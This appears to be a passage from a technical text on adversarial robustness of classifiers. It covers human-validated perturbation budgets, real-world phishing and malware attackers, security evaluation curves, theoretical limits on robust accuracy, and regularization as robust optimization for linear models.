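Ordinary attacks try to change the model's label while the true label stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues tried the reverse, changing the true label while the model's label stays the same. Their program took 100 test digits, found the closest image of a different digit for each, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moved the original towards it as far as the budget permitted. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered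 digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw it gave it the same new label.

| ℓ∞ budget | New label, automatic changes | New label, changes by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The researchers then ran these images through a classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 automatic alterations at that budget, it returned the original label 96% of the time, consistent with the proof, but matched the human labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade alterations it matched them 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. The proof was correct, but the changes it covered included some that altered the true label.

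On images where automatic alterations with a budget of 0.3 had changed people's labels, an undefended network matched the new labels 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at 0.3 never did. Networks trained with budgets below 0.1 also did worse than the undefended one, so a smaller budget reduces the problem but does not remove it.

MNIST makes this failure easy to miss because its pixels are nearly all black (0) or white (1). A classifier can become stable under changes of up to 0.4 by treating every value below 0.5 as black and every value above it as white, since no such change can move a fully black or white pixel across the threshold. But this also erases a grey stroke with a value of 0.4, which a person can clearly see. Since the test set contains hardly any digits drawn in grey, neither clean accuracy nor certified accuracy reveals the mistake. Adding small rotations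 and shifts to the training attacks made the models agree with people more often, but they still did worse than the undefended network.

Choosing a better ε can't fully solve the problem, because the distance between two images doesn't reliably indicate whether they have the same label. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph of a goldfinch in which an ℓ2 change of length 19 replaces the bird with a pineapple. Random noise of the same length barely affects the picture. If the model must tolerate every change up to length 19, it must ignore the pineapple, but a lower limit excludes the harmless noise. A distance that always ranked images with the same label as closer than images with different labels would avoid this conflict. But with such a distance, anyone could classify every input correctly by copying the label of the nearest labelled example, so finding the distance is as hard as solving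 the original task.

Even the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 may be slightly too wide. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier that reached 74% accuracy under a strong attack at this budget, a record at the time. In a small study, they showed people altered images that had fooled the classifier. They estimated that about 10% of all attacked test images no longer fit their original labels, so a model that classified images as people do would score about 90%. The estimate is rough, and it comes from attacks on a robust network, which tend to produce more meaningful changes than attacks on an ordinary one. It still suggests that 100% robust accuracy is the wrong target at 8/255.

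A builder can check a proposed S before training by asking people to label inputs altered to the full budget. Random alterations are not enough, because in the MNIST results at 0.4, even an automatic search designed to find label changes missed most of those that a person with an image editor could make.

### Whether real attackers need small changes

Gilmer and colleagues also looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need changes that nobody could notice, and found no convincing case. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or add a wide border, because viewers don't mind. A spammer can design an image from scratch instead of subtly altering an existing one. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which is easier than computing a subtle pattern for it.

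An attacker who can choose the original input may not need to change anything. If a classifier is less than 100% accurate on unaltered inputs, the attacker can keep submitting them until it gets one wrong. Robust training often lowers this accuracy, which makes the attack easier. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one robust model was a better choice than an ordinary one only if attackers of the expected kind were present at least 7.1% of the time.

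Evidence from deployed systems mostly supports the objection. Apruzzese and colleagues found no incident involving gradient-based adversarial examples in a public database of AI failures. They also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which had given uncertain results for 9,000 web pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike the training data, and a small sample of the rest used tricks known for decades. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and relied only on its knowledge of phishing.

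The phishing sample, however, contains only pages that the detector was unsure about. An attack that aims for the most confident error would leave the detector sure that the page was legitimate, so the sample would exclude that page. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that some real attackers may compute gradients, but can't yet prove that any do.

In a later study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected about 451,000 real phishing pages and examined 6,000 detection failures by hand. Many attackers had made simple, visible changes, such as removing a logo, recolouring it or writing "facebook" in capitals. When the researchers altered logos themselves, both visible edits and computed perturbations defeated logo-based detectors. Attackers apparently use the simple methods because they take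 little effort and still work.

More technical attacks do exist. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) reviews cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue that includes both real attacks and exercises by security researchers. In one case, the attackers trained a copy of the email security company Proofpoint's detector and used it to design messages that evaded the original. The review finds that attackers commonly start by finding a way to query the model without limit.

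The objection makes two claims. The first, that attackers don't compute gradients, affects only how they search for changes within S. An attacker without gradients can try random changes and keep the best, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes, but a model that is stable on all of S resists both this and gradient-based search. The second claim, that attackers make large, visible changes, is more serious because those changes lie outside the usual norm balls.

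Defenders of norm balls reply that small changes are a minimum test. Carlini and colleagues concede that these sets don't match real threats well, but argue that a model that fails on them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. Croce and colleagues likewise call this kind of robustness necessary but not sufficient. The reply is strictly correct if the real attacker can make all of these small changes, because adding more changes to S can never raise robust accuracy. The test makes sense for image files uploaded to a website, since the uploader can usually alter every pixel slightly. It makes less sense for network traffic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that links between traffic features rule out many computed changes, and that the drawbacks of defending against them outweigh the benefits.

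Small changes also matter when there is no attacker. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but a deliberate search for the worst case might find it quickly.

The minimum test is therefore useful for comparing training methods, but passing it doesn't make a product secure. The MNIST classifier that passed it at 0.3 scored 0% when only the background changed. The builder of a phishing detector should add missing, stretched and recoloured logos to S before considering faint pixel noise.

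### Accuracy across a range of budgets

Nobody knows exactly how far an attacker will go, so testing a model at a single budget is not enough. Biggio and Roli recommend a security evaluation curve, which plots accuracy against the attack budget. The curve starts at clean accuracy, where the budget is zero, and falls as the budget grows. Two models' curves can cross, so the model with higher clean accuracy may be the less accurate one under attack.

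Many papers instead report the smallest change that fools the model, averaged over the test images. This average can hide large differences between images. For example, if fooling model A takes a change of 6/255 on every image, while fooling model B takes 1/255 on half the images and 11/255 on the other half, the average is 6/255 for both models.

| Budget | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
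| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 50% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 50% |
| 12/255 | 0% | 0% |

Model A is better if the attacker is limited to 4/255, and model B is better at 8/255. Only the curve shows this difference.

Biggio and Roli accept minimal changes for studying a model's sensitivity, but for security tests they prefer attacks that aim for the most confident error. Such attacks are especially useful when the attacker knows the model only through a copy. An input that barely crosses the copy's decision boundary may still be on the correct side of the real model's boundary, but both models are more likely to misclassify an input far beyond the copy's boundary.

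They applied the method to the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot that had learned to recognize 28 objects such as cups and detergent bottles. One version of the system rejected images far from the training data. It made a few more errors than the other versions when there was no attack. It was more accurate than they were under small ℓ2 changes, but this advantage disappeared under larger ones, so a test at one small budget would have overstated the benefit of rejection.

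Curves are also useful for models trained with a fixed budget, because a model's protection can end abruptly beyond that budget. According to Tramèr and colleagues, an MNIST network trained with a budget of 0.3 has very little robustness at 0.4. The builder should therefore extend the curve well past the training budget and have people check the altered inputs at each step to see where the true labels start to change.

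## When a stable and accurate model can exist and be learned

A perturbation set can be so large that no classifier is both accurate and stable on it. Even when such a classifier exists, there may be too little training data to find it, or the network may be too small to represent it. Developers can learn much about these limits before a full training run.

### Classes more than 2ε apart

Suppose any two inputs with different labels are more than 2ε apart, and a classifier gives every input the label of the nearest class. If an attacker moves an input x by at most ε, the altered input is still within ε of x's own class. Every other class is more than 2ε from x, so it is more than ε from the altered input. The nearest class is therefore still the correct one, and robust accuracy is 100%. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) proved a version of this result in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs.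 Robustness*. They also pointed out that this classifier's scores are smooth, because the distance to a class can't change by more than the input moves.

Perfect robust accuracy is impossible if two inputs from different classes are 2ε apart or less, where ε is the farthest the attacker can move an input. The attacker can move both inputs to the point midway between them, and any label the classifier gives there is wrong for one of the two. If the inputs have identical features before the attack, even clean accuracy can't be perfect.

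Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance between the closest images with different labels in four datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the ImageNet classes).

| Dataset | Budget ε | 2ε | Closest pair within the training set | Closest pair of a test and a training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
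| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The distances exclude a few bad images. SVHN had one duplicate with conflicting labels and one very noisy picture, and Restricted ImageNet had three pairs of duplicates and two noisy pictures. With these removed, every distance is well above 2ε. The MNIST budget in the table is mild, though. Some MNIST defences use a budget of 0.4, which makes 2ε 0.8. This is more than the MNIST distance of 0.737, so at least two training digits with different labels are too close together for a model to be accurate and stable on both.

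This is encouraging for image classification, but the test is easy to pass. Two CIFAR-10 images are 0.212 apart under ℓ∞ even if only one of their 3,072 values differs by that much. The measurement also leaves out any image that isn't in the dataset, including the altered MNIST digits that Tramèr and colleagues made by hand. A budget of 0.3 passes the test on MNIST because twice that, 0.6, is less than 0.737, yet their changes of 0.3 turned some digits into others.

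Yang and colleagues' classifier also requires knowing every possible member of each class. A classifier that instead copies the label of the nearest training example can fail badly even when the classes are well separated. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies an artificial task with two spheres around the same centre, with radii 1 and 1.3. The spheres are 0.3 apart, so a classifier that checks whether an input's length is above 1.15 is always right and tolerates any ℓ2 change below 0.15. But in 500 dimensions, two random points on the outer sphere are usually about 1.84 apart, while a random outer point and a random inner point are only about 1.64 apart. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) notes that a nearest-neighbour classifier therefore mislabels points on the outer sphere.

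Adding training examples hardly helps, because they cover too little of the space around the data. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives an upper bound on how much of the region within ε of a sphere also lies within ε of at least one training example. For a sphere of radius 1 with ε = 1, the bound is the number of examples divided by 2^n, where n is the dimension of the space. A trillion examples in 100 dimensions therefore cover less than one part in 10^18 of the region, so even a model that is stable around every training example still has to generalize to nearly all of it.

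### Features that survive the change

An accurate classifier may depend on features that the attacker can reverse. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) built a simple task in which every very accurate classifier depends on such features. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability q and −y otherwise. The other n features are weak, and each follows a normal distribution with mean η·y and variance 1.

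With q = 0.95, n = 100 and η = 0.3, a single weak feature matches the label's sign about 62% of the time. The average of all 100 has a mean of 0.3 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1, so it has the right sign unless it falls at least three standard deviations below its mean.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.6 can shift every weak feature by 0.6 against the label. The average then has a mean of −0.3 and is wrong as often as it was right before the attack. The strong feature can only move from 1 to 0.4 or from −1 to −0.4, so its sign doesn't change.

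| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the average weak feature | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% |

No cleverer combination gets the best of both. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ and the budget is at least 2η, then

robust accuracy ≤ q/(1 − q) · δ

For q = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy, robust accuracy can also be 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature achieves this.

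The proof compares altered inputs with natural inputs that look the same. After the attack, the weak features of a +1 input look exactly like those of a −1 input, while the strong feature usually still points to +1. An unaltered −1 input looks like this when its strong feature is wrong, which happens 5% of the time. A classifier that predicts +1 for such inputs is therefore right about the altered ones and wrong about the natural ones, and the altered ones are 95/5 = 19 times as common.

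The limit comes from the task itself, so more data can't remove it, but the training objective still matters. Tsipras and colleagues proved that on a slightly easier version of the task (η at least 4/√n, which is 0.4 for 100 features), a linear support vector machine trained in the ordinary way has over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Training the same machine on the worst-case loss gives it 95% clean and robust accuracy.

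Yang and colleagues reply that this task is unlike classifying real images. Its normal distributions overlap, so the classes aren't separated, and the theorem needs a budget as large as the distance between the class means. They conclude that the trade-off is not inherent in image classification, because image budgets are far smaller than the distances they measured.

Their measurement alone isn't enough to establish that conclusion, because the artificial task would pass the same test. Two of its examples can lie within 2ε = 1.2 of each other only if none of the 100 weak features differs by more than 1.2. For two examples with opposite labels, the chance of that is around 10^−25. A dataset of 100,000 examples would look perfectly separated, even though no classifier for the task can have both 99% clean accuracy and more than 19% robust accuracy.

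Yang and colleagues have better evidence in their training results. On SVHN they added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, to an existing robust training method. Robust accuracy under a ten-step attack rose from 54% to 62%, and clean accuracy rose from about 92% to 94%. If both can improve together, the earlier model was not yet at any limit that the data impose. (A later section covers the accuracy gap that remains in practice.)

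### Robust and non-robust features in real images

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that real photographs contain many weak features of this kind. The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input. A useful, non-robust feature meets only the first condition.

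In the example above, the strong feature has an average of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 without an attack and 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 under attack, so it is robustly useful. A weak feature goes from 0.3 to −0.3 (ignoring a small rescaling). Ordinary training encourages the model to use both kinds of feature, since both lower the average loss on unaltered inputs.

Nobody can list the features of a deep network this way, so Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by rewriting the training set. In one experiment they gave each CIFAR-10 image a random target label and added a small adversarial change that made an ordinary network predict that label. A picture of a dog might get the label "cat" and still look like a dog. They then trained a new network on these pictures, and it classified unaltered test images well. Only the adversarial changes matched the labels, so the changes for "cat" must have contained patterns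 that also appear in real pictures of cats.

The other experiment was meant to keep only the features that a robust network uses. For each training image, the researchers altered an unrelated image until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded to both in the same way. They gave the altered image the training image's label. Ordinary training on these altered images produced a network with some robustness. When the images were made using an ordinary network instead, training on them gave good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

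This second result is weaker than it first appeared. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. A network trained on the mislabelled pictures again learned to classify normal images. But ordinary training on the "robust" images gave only 2.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues found that these images still contain non-robust features, so filtering the data is no substitute for robust training.

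Crawford and colleagues also showed that some adversarial examples use no features of the data, a possibility Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for. They tested each altered image on four more networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points, and called it a bug if it fooled only the attacked network. Bugs are fragile. After small random crops, flips and rotations, about 86% of images designed to fool only one network went back to their correct label, whereas 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong one. Bugs were common among the smallest successful changes, while larger attacks mostly used real features.

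Removing a model's bugs loses no useful information, but removing its non-robust features may lower clean accuracy, because those features help on unaltered images. Adversarial training protected against both kinds of vulnerability in these tests. On CIFAR-10, most successful attacks on the robust network worked through features only once the changes reached about 32/255.

### Enough training data

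A stable classifier may exist even when the available data are not enough to learn it. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a task with n values per input. Each input is a vector θ for class +1, or −θ for class −1, plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ in every value. A typical entry of θ has size 1, but σ can be much larger, up to a constant times n^(1/4).

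One labelled example is enough to reach 99% clean accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. A number of examples proportional to ε²·√n is enough to reach 99% robust accuracy against ℓ∞ changes of size ε. With fewer examples by a factor of about log n, every learning algorithm misclassifies about half of the inputs under attack.

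An invented case shows where the gap comes from. Let n = 10,000, let every entry of θ be +1 or −1, and let σ = 5. Weights learned from a single training example are mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels when the classifier scores a new input. The score of a +1 input averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time.

Under attack, the noise in the weights no longer cancels out, because the worst ℓ∞ change lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With noisy weights averaging 4.1 in absolute value and ε = 0.5, the score drops by about 20,300, which puts it far below zero. Averaging 25 examples reduces the noise in each weight from 5 to 1 and the average absolute weight to about 1.17. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 5,800, leaving it at about 4,200, six standard deviations on the correct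 side of zero.

This calculation is for a linear classifier, but Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound applies to every learner. In their proof θ is random, and the training examples give the learner only a rough estimate z of it. With few examples, every entry of z is smaller than ε, so the attacker can subtract z from each +1 input and add it to each −1 input. Given only the training data, the altered inputs of both classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can do better than random guessing.

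How much extra data a real task needs depends on its structure. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed inputs whose values are all exactly +1 or −1, each agreeing with the class slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every value to +1 or −1, like the black-and-white threshold described earlier for MNIST, can be robust to any change smaller than 1 after one example. On MNIST, a rounding layer greatly reduced the number of images that robust training needed, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

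They also trained networks on random subsets of three image collections. Reaching any given accuracy took far more images for robust classification than for ordinary classification. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did.

### Enough parameters

A model with as many parameters as training examples can usually fit them all. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting them smoothly can take many more. For N training examples with n values each and a model with p parameters, the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant L must be at least of the order

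L ≥ √(N·n / p)

The proof requires three conditions:

- The model's output changes smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters aren't astronomically large.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function has nearly the same value on almost all of them. A mixture of several such groups is also allowed.
- The labels contain some noise, and the model fits the training labels more closely than the noise would allow a perfect predictor to.

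The last condition means that the model has partly memorized random labels, which is hard to do smoothly. By isoperimetry, a function with a small L can't take the value +1 on many inputs and −1 on many others. One of the two values can occur on a share of at most about e^(−n/L²) of the inputs. The chance that a particular function fits N random labels is therefore about e^(−N·n/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about e^(p − N·n/L²). This is negligible unless p is at least N·n/L², which is the bound above rearranged.

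MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so N·n is about 47 million. With 60,000 parameters, the bound on L is on the order of √784 = 28. Reducing it to the order of 1 requires about 47 million parameters.

The real requirement is probably lower, because images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. Bubeck and Sellke assumed between 15 and 150 effective dimensions for MNIST, which gives an estimate of 1 to 10 million parameters. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at around 3 million. The estimate is too high, but much closer to these results than the one-parameter-per-example rule. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimated 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robustly trained networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion.

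Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative. Their theorem is about training error and ℓ2 changes, while the experiments measured test accuracy under ℓ∞ changes. L also describes the model at its steepest point in the input space, which may be far from any real image. The bound is only a minimum, so a huge network can still be unstable.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the second condition from Bubeck and Sellke's bound, which then falls to √(N/p). For general data, a number of parameters proportional to the number of examples may therefore be enough. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes extensions from squared error to the losses that classifiers commonly use. Stopping training before the network begins to memorize avoids the condition on noise. The original bound still applies, almost unchanged, to a small network made by compressing a large robust one.

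Even with enough data and parameters, finding a robust classifier can take too much computation. Yang and colleagues cite a construction by Bubeck and co-workers in which an accurate classifier is easy to learn but one that is also robust is much harder to learn. Such constructions describe the worst case, and it is unclear how close real image tasks come to it.

### Whether adversarial examples are inevitable

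Several papers from 2018 argue that in high dimensions every classifier has adversarial examples near most inputs. They rely on the fact that if a region covers half of a sphere in thousands of dimensions, almost every point on the sphere is in the region or a short distance from it. In three dimensions, the points within that distance would add only a narrow strip to the region. If a classifier assigns at most half of the sphere to one class, the rest covers at least half, so almost every point in that class is a short distance from points the classifier labels differently.

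Gilmer and colleagues applied this to their two spheres. If a classifier makes errors on a fixed share of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most on the order of 1/√n, however the errors are arranged. With an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, that distance is at most about 0.10. Cutting the error rate to one in a million raises the limit only to about 0.21.

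Their experiments came close to this limit. One network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million random test points, but a search along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

But the errors were avoidable. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network that squares its internal values, which suits a task that depends on length, and it became provably perfect with unlimited training data. When trained on a million examples, it again made no errors in 20 million tests, although more than half of the 500 numbers that determine its decision boundary were outside the correct range. When they started it from a perfect solution and trained it as usual, adversarial examples reappeared within 1,000 steps while the average loss kept falling.

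Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument to images. Let U be the highest density of a class compared with spreading its images evenly over all possible images. If the classifier assigns the class to at most half of all possible images, then the share of the class that is misclassified or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance ε is at least

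1 − U · e^(−2πε²) / (2πε)

For an evenly spread class (U = 1) at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, this is about 93%. The guarantee disappears once U exceeds about 15. Restricting four pixel values to the darker half of their range gives U = 16, and real photographs are far more restricted. For ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, the formula's result is negative even at U = 1, so it rules out nothing.

Shafahi and colleagues show that having more pixels does not by itself make images easier to attack. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones and proved that the best possible robustness stays the same if the ℓ2 budget grows in proportion to the image's width. In their experiments, digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels were much harder to attack than CIFAR-10 images with 3,072 values, which they attribute to the photographs being more varied. They call the question of whether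 adversarial examples are inevitable ill-posed, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the norm.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume instead that a smooth function generates every image from k independent, normally distributed numbers. If the function has Lipschitz constant L and no class makes up more than half of the images, at least 83% of images have an adversarial example within a distance of 2L. If L = 1 and the images are scaled to a typical length of about √k, this distance is a fifth of an image's length for k = 100 and a fiftieth for k = 10,000.

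But the result applies to every classifier, including people. Fawzi and colleagues accept this and conclude that if human vision is stable under small changes, natural images can't come from such a smooth, high-dimensional source. Schmidt and colleagues object that the argument doesn't explain why the same altered pictures fool networks but not people.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) proves that several kinds of image network have adversarial examples when their weights are random. Training changes the weights, so this result explains why networks start out vulnerable but doesn't show that they must remain vulnerable after training.

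*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) shows that all the pessimistic results depend on the data being spread out. It proves that if a classifier is robust at an ℓ2 budget ε with an error of at most δ, then at least one class has at least a fraction 1 − δ of its inputs in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the input dimension n. Robustly classified inputs must lie at least ε inside the class boundary, and that interior has very little volume in high dimensions. For example, reducing the radius of a ball by 1% in 3,072 dimensions leaves only about 4 × 10^−14 of its volume.

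Concentration alone isn't enough, because two classes could be concentrated in the same place. Pal and colleagues add a separation condition. Suppose each class has a region that contains all but a share δ of its inputs, and at most a share γ of its inputs lie within 2ε of the other classes' regions. Then some classifier has a robust error of at most δ + γ. For example, if δ = 1% and γ = 2%, robust accuracy of at least 97% is possible. This condition is looser than requiring all classes to be 2ε apart, because it allows a few exceptions.

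The impossibility theorems are compatible with Pal and colleagues' theorem because they apply to spread-out data, while Pal and colleagues assume concentrated, separated data. Natural images look much more like the second kind, since neighbouring pixels are similar and people easily recognize slightly altered pictures. But nobody knows the exact distribution of natural images, and Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists without giving a general way to find it. For images at the standard budgets, the shortage of data and the limits of training are better supported explanations of low robust accuracy than any geometric limit.

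### Checks to run before training

The simplest check is to find, for every input, the nearest input with a different label. The two conflict if they are closer than 2ε. Conflicting pairs are often duplicates or labelling mistakes, as in SVHN, and can be removed without harm. Any that remain limit the robust accuracy of every model. If 10,000 test inputs contain 150 conflicting pairs that share no members, any classifier must fail on at least one input in each pair, so its robust accuracy on that test set can't exceed 98.5%. Yang and colleagues report that more refined versions of this calculation give no such limit for the standard image datasets at the usual values of ε.

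How far apart malicious and legitimate files must be depends on who can alter inputs. If only malware writers can, the relevant distance is ε instead of 2ε, because a conflict arises only when an allowed change gives a malicious file the same features as a legitimate one. For the PDF detector whose attacker can add up to ten keywords, the builder can check for conflicts by searching for pairs in which the legitimate file contains every keyword at least as many times as the malicious one and has at most ten more keywords in total.

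For data with meaningful individual features, the next step is to find which ones stay predictive under attack. In a two-class task with an ℓ∞ budget of ε, this means averaging y·f(x) for each feature, subtracting ε, and keeping the features for which the result is positive, as in the example with 100 weak features. An ordinary linear model trained on those features gives a rough estimate of the clean accuracy a robust model can reach. Tsipras and colleagues did something similar on MNIST, using only the pixels most strongly related to the label. Their model was robust without adversarial training, and adding weaker pixels raised its clean accuracy but lowered its robustness.

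For images and text, where individual input values mean little, small trial runs are more informative. The builder can train robustly on, say, 10%, 30% and 100% of the data and plot clean and robust accuracy, as Schmidt and colleagues did. If robust accuracy is still climbing at 100%, more data will probably help. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) also describes methods that estimate the best possible robustness on a dataset from how concentrated its inputs are.

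A trial run can also help show whether a network is short of data or parameters. If it can't classify its training images under attack, it is probably too small, or the attack's budget is too large. When Yang and colleagues trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10, it classified about 93% of the training images correctly under attack but only 44% of the test images. In such a case, the builder should look for more images or better ways to prevent overfitting before adding parameters.

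## Penalizing sensitivity: exact for linear models, approximate for networks

The min-max objective requires finding the worst allowed change to every training input. For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the effect of that change, so the builder can train a robust model by penalizing its weights, without running attacks. For a neural network, the same formula is an approximation, and its error can be large enough to make the penalty useless.

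### The worst change to a linear score

Take two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a score w·x + b and a threshold at zero. The margin y·(w·x + b) is positive if the predicted label is correct. The worst margin under attack follows in three steps:

1. A change δ adds y·(w·δ) to the margin, and the attacker can influence nothing else.
2. The attacker wants this term to be as negative as possible. A norm ball that contains δ also contains −δ, so the lowest value is minus the largest value of w·δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.
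3. That largest value is ε times the largest value of w·δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1. Mathematicians call the latter the dual norm of w and write it ‖w‖*.

The worst margin is therefore

y·(w·x + b) − ε·‖w‖*

The dual norm depends on how the budget measures the change.

| Budget on the change | Worst change | Dual norm of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | move every input by ε in the harmful direction | ℓ1, the sum of absolute weights |
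| ℓ2 | move in a straight line along the weight vector | ℓ2, the length of the weight vector |
| ℓ1 | spend the whole budget on the input with the largest weight | ℓ∞, the largest absolute weight |

Suppose w = (3, −1, 0.5), b = 0, x = (1, 1, 2) and the true label is +1. The score is 3 − 1 + 1 = 3, so an attacker can flip the prediction once ε·‖w‖* exceeds 3. Under ℓ∞ the dual norm is 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5, so the limit on ε is 3/4.5, or about 0.67. Lowering the first and third inputs by that amount and raising the second by the same amount brings the score to zero. Under ℓ1 the attacker can bring the score to zero by changing only the first input, from 1 to 0.

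A second classifier with weights (1.5, −1.5, 1.5) gives the same input the same score of 3, and its absolute weights also add up to 4.5.

| Budget | (3, −1, 0.5) flips at | (1.5, −1.5, 1.5) flips at |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| ℓ2 | 0.94 | 1.15 |
| ℓ1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The two classifiers are equally stable if the attacker can change every input a little, but the one with even weights tolerates twice as much change if the attacker has to concentrate on a few inputs.

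The usual losses fall as the margin rises, so the worst loss is simply the loss at the worst margin. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, which is 1 minus the margin, or zero if the margin is above 1. For m training examples, the min-max objective becomes

min over w, b of Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ·(w·xᵢ + b) + ε·‖w‖*)

The remaining problem has no inner maximization and is convex, so a standard solver can find its true minimum. The formula is exact when S is a complete norm ball. If S has further limits, such as keeping pixel values between 0 and 1 or only letting the attacker add keywords, the worst allowed change may do less damage than the formula predicts.

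### Regularization as robust optimization

This objective looks much like an ordinary support vector machine, which minimizes

c·‖w‖* + Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ·(w·xᵢ + b))

The first term is a regularizer, a penalty that people usually add to stop a model from fitting chance patterns in the training data. In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved that the regularized loss equals the worst hinge loss an adversary can cause by moving the training examples, if the lengths of the moves add up to at most c. The equality holds for every w and b, provided no linear classifier separates the training data perfectly.

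The theorem requires non-separable data because every linear classifier then misclassifies at least one example. That example's hinge loss is already above zero, so any further drop in its margin raises the loss by the same amount, and an adversary who uses the whole budget on it adds exactly c·‖w‖*. Spreading the budget over several examples can't add more, because moving an example by some distance never raises its loss by more than that distance times ‖w‖*. If the data are separable, the regularized loss is still an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but the two may differ. This case includes some nonlinear support vector machines, such as those with Gaussian kernels, which can always separate their training data.

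The adversary in the theorem is much weaker than an evasion attacker, because all the training examples share one budget. With 1,000 examples and c = 1, the adversary can move one example by 1 or all of them by 0.001. An evasion attacker with a budget of 0.1 for each input could move them by a total of 100. Xu and colleagues consider separate budgets too pessimistic, since they allow every example to undergo its worst change at once. That objection is fair for measurement noise, but a malware writer can alter every file, so a builder who expects evasion should put ε·‖w‖* inside each example's loss, as in the min-max objective above. Examples with comfortably large margins then add nothing to the loss, whereas the ordinary regularizer keeps pushing the weights down.

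Even so, the theorem helps with choosing a regularizer. The standard ℓ2 penalty protects against changes of limited Euclidean length. An ℓ1 penalty on the weights, popular because it sets most of them to zero, protects against small changes to every input. An ℓ∞ penalty, which limits the largest weight, protects against large changes to a few inputs. An ℓ1 penalty makes a spam filter compact but protects it against the wrong kind of attack, because a spammer adds a few well-chosen words and leaves the rest of the message unchanged.

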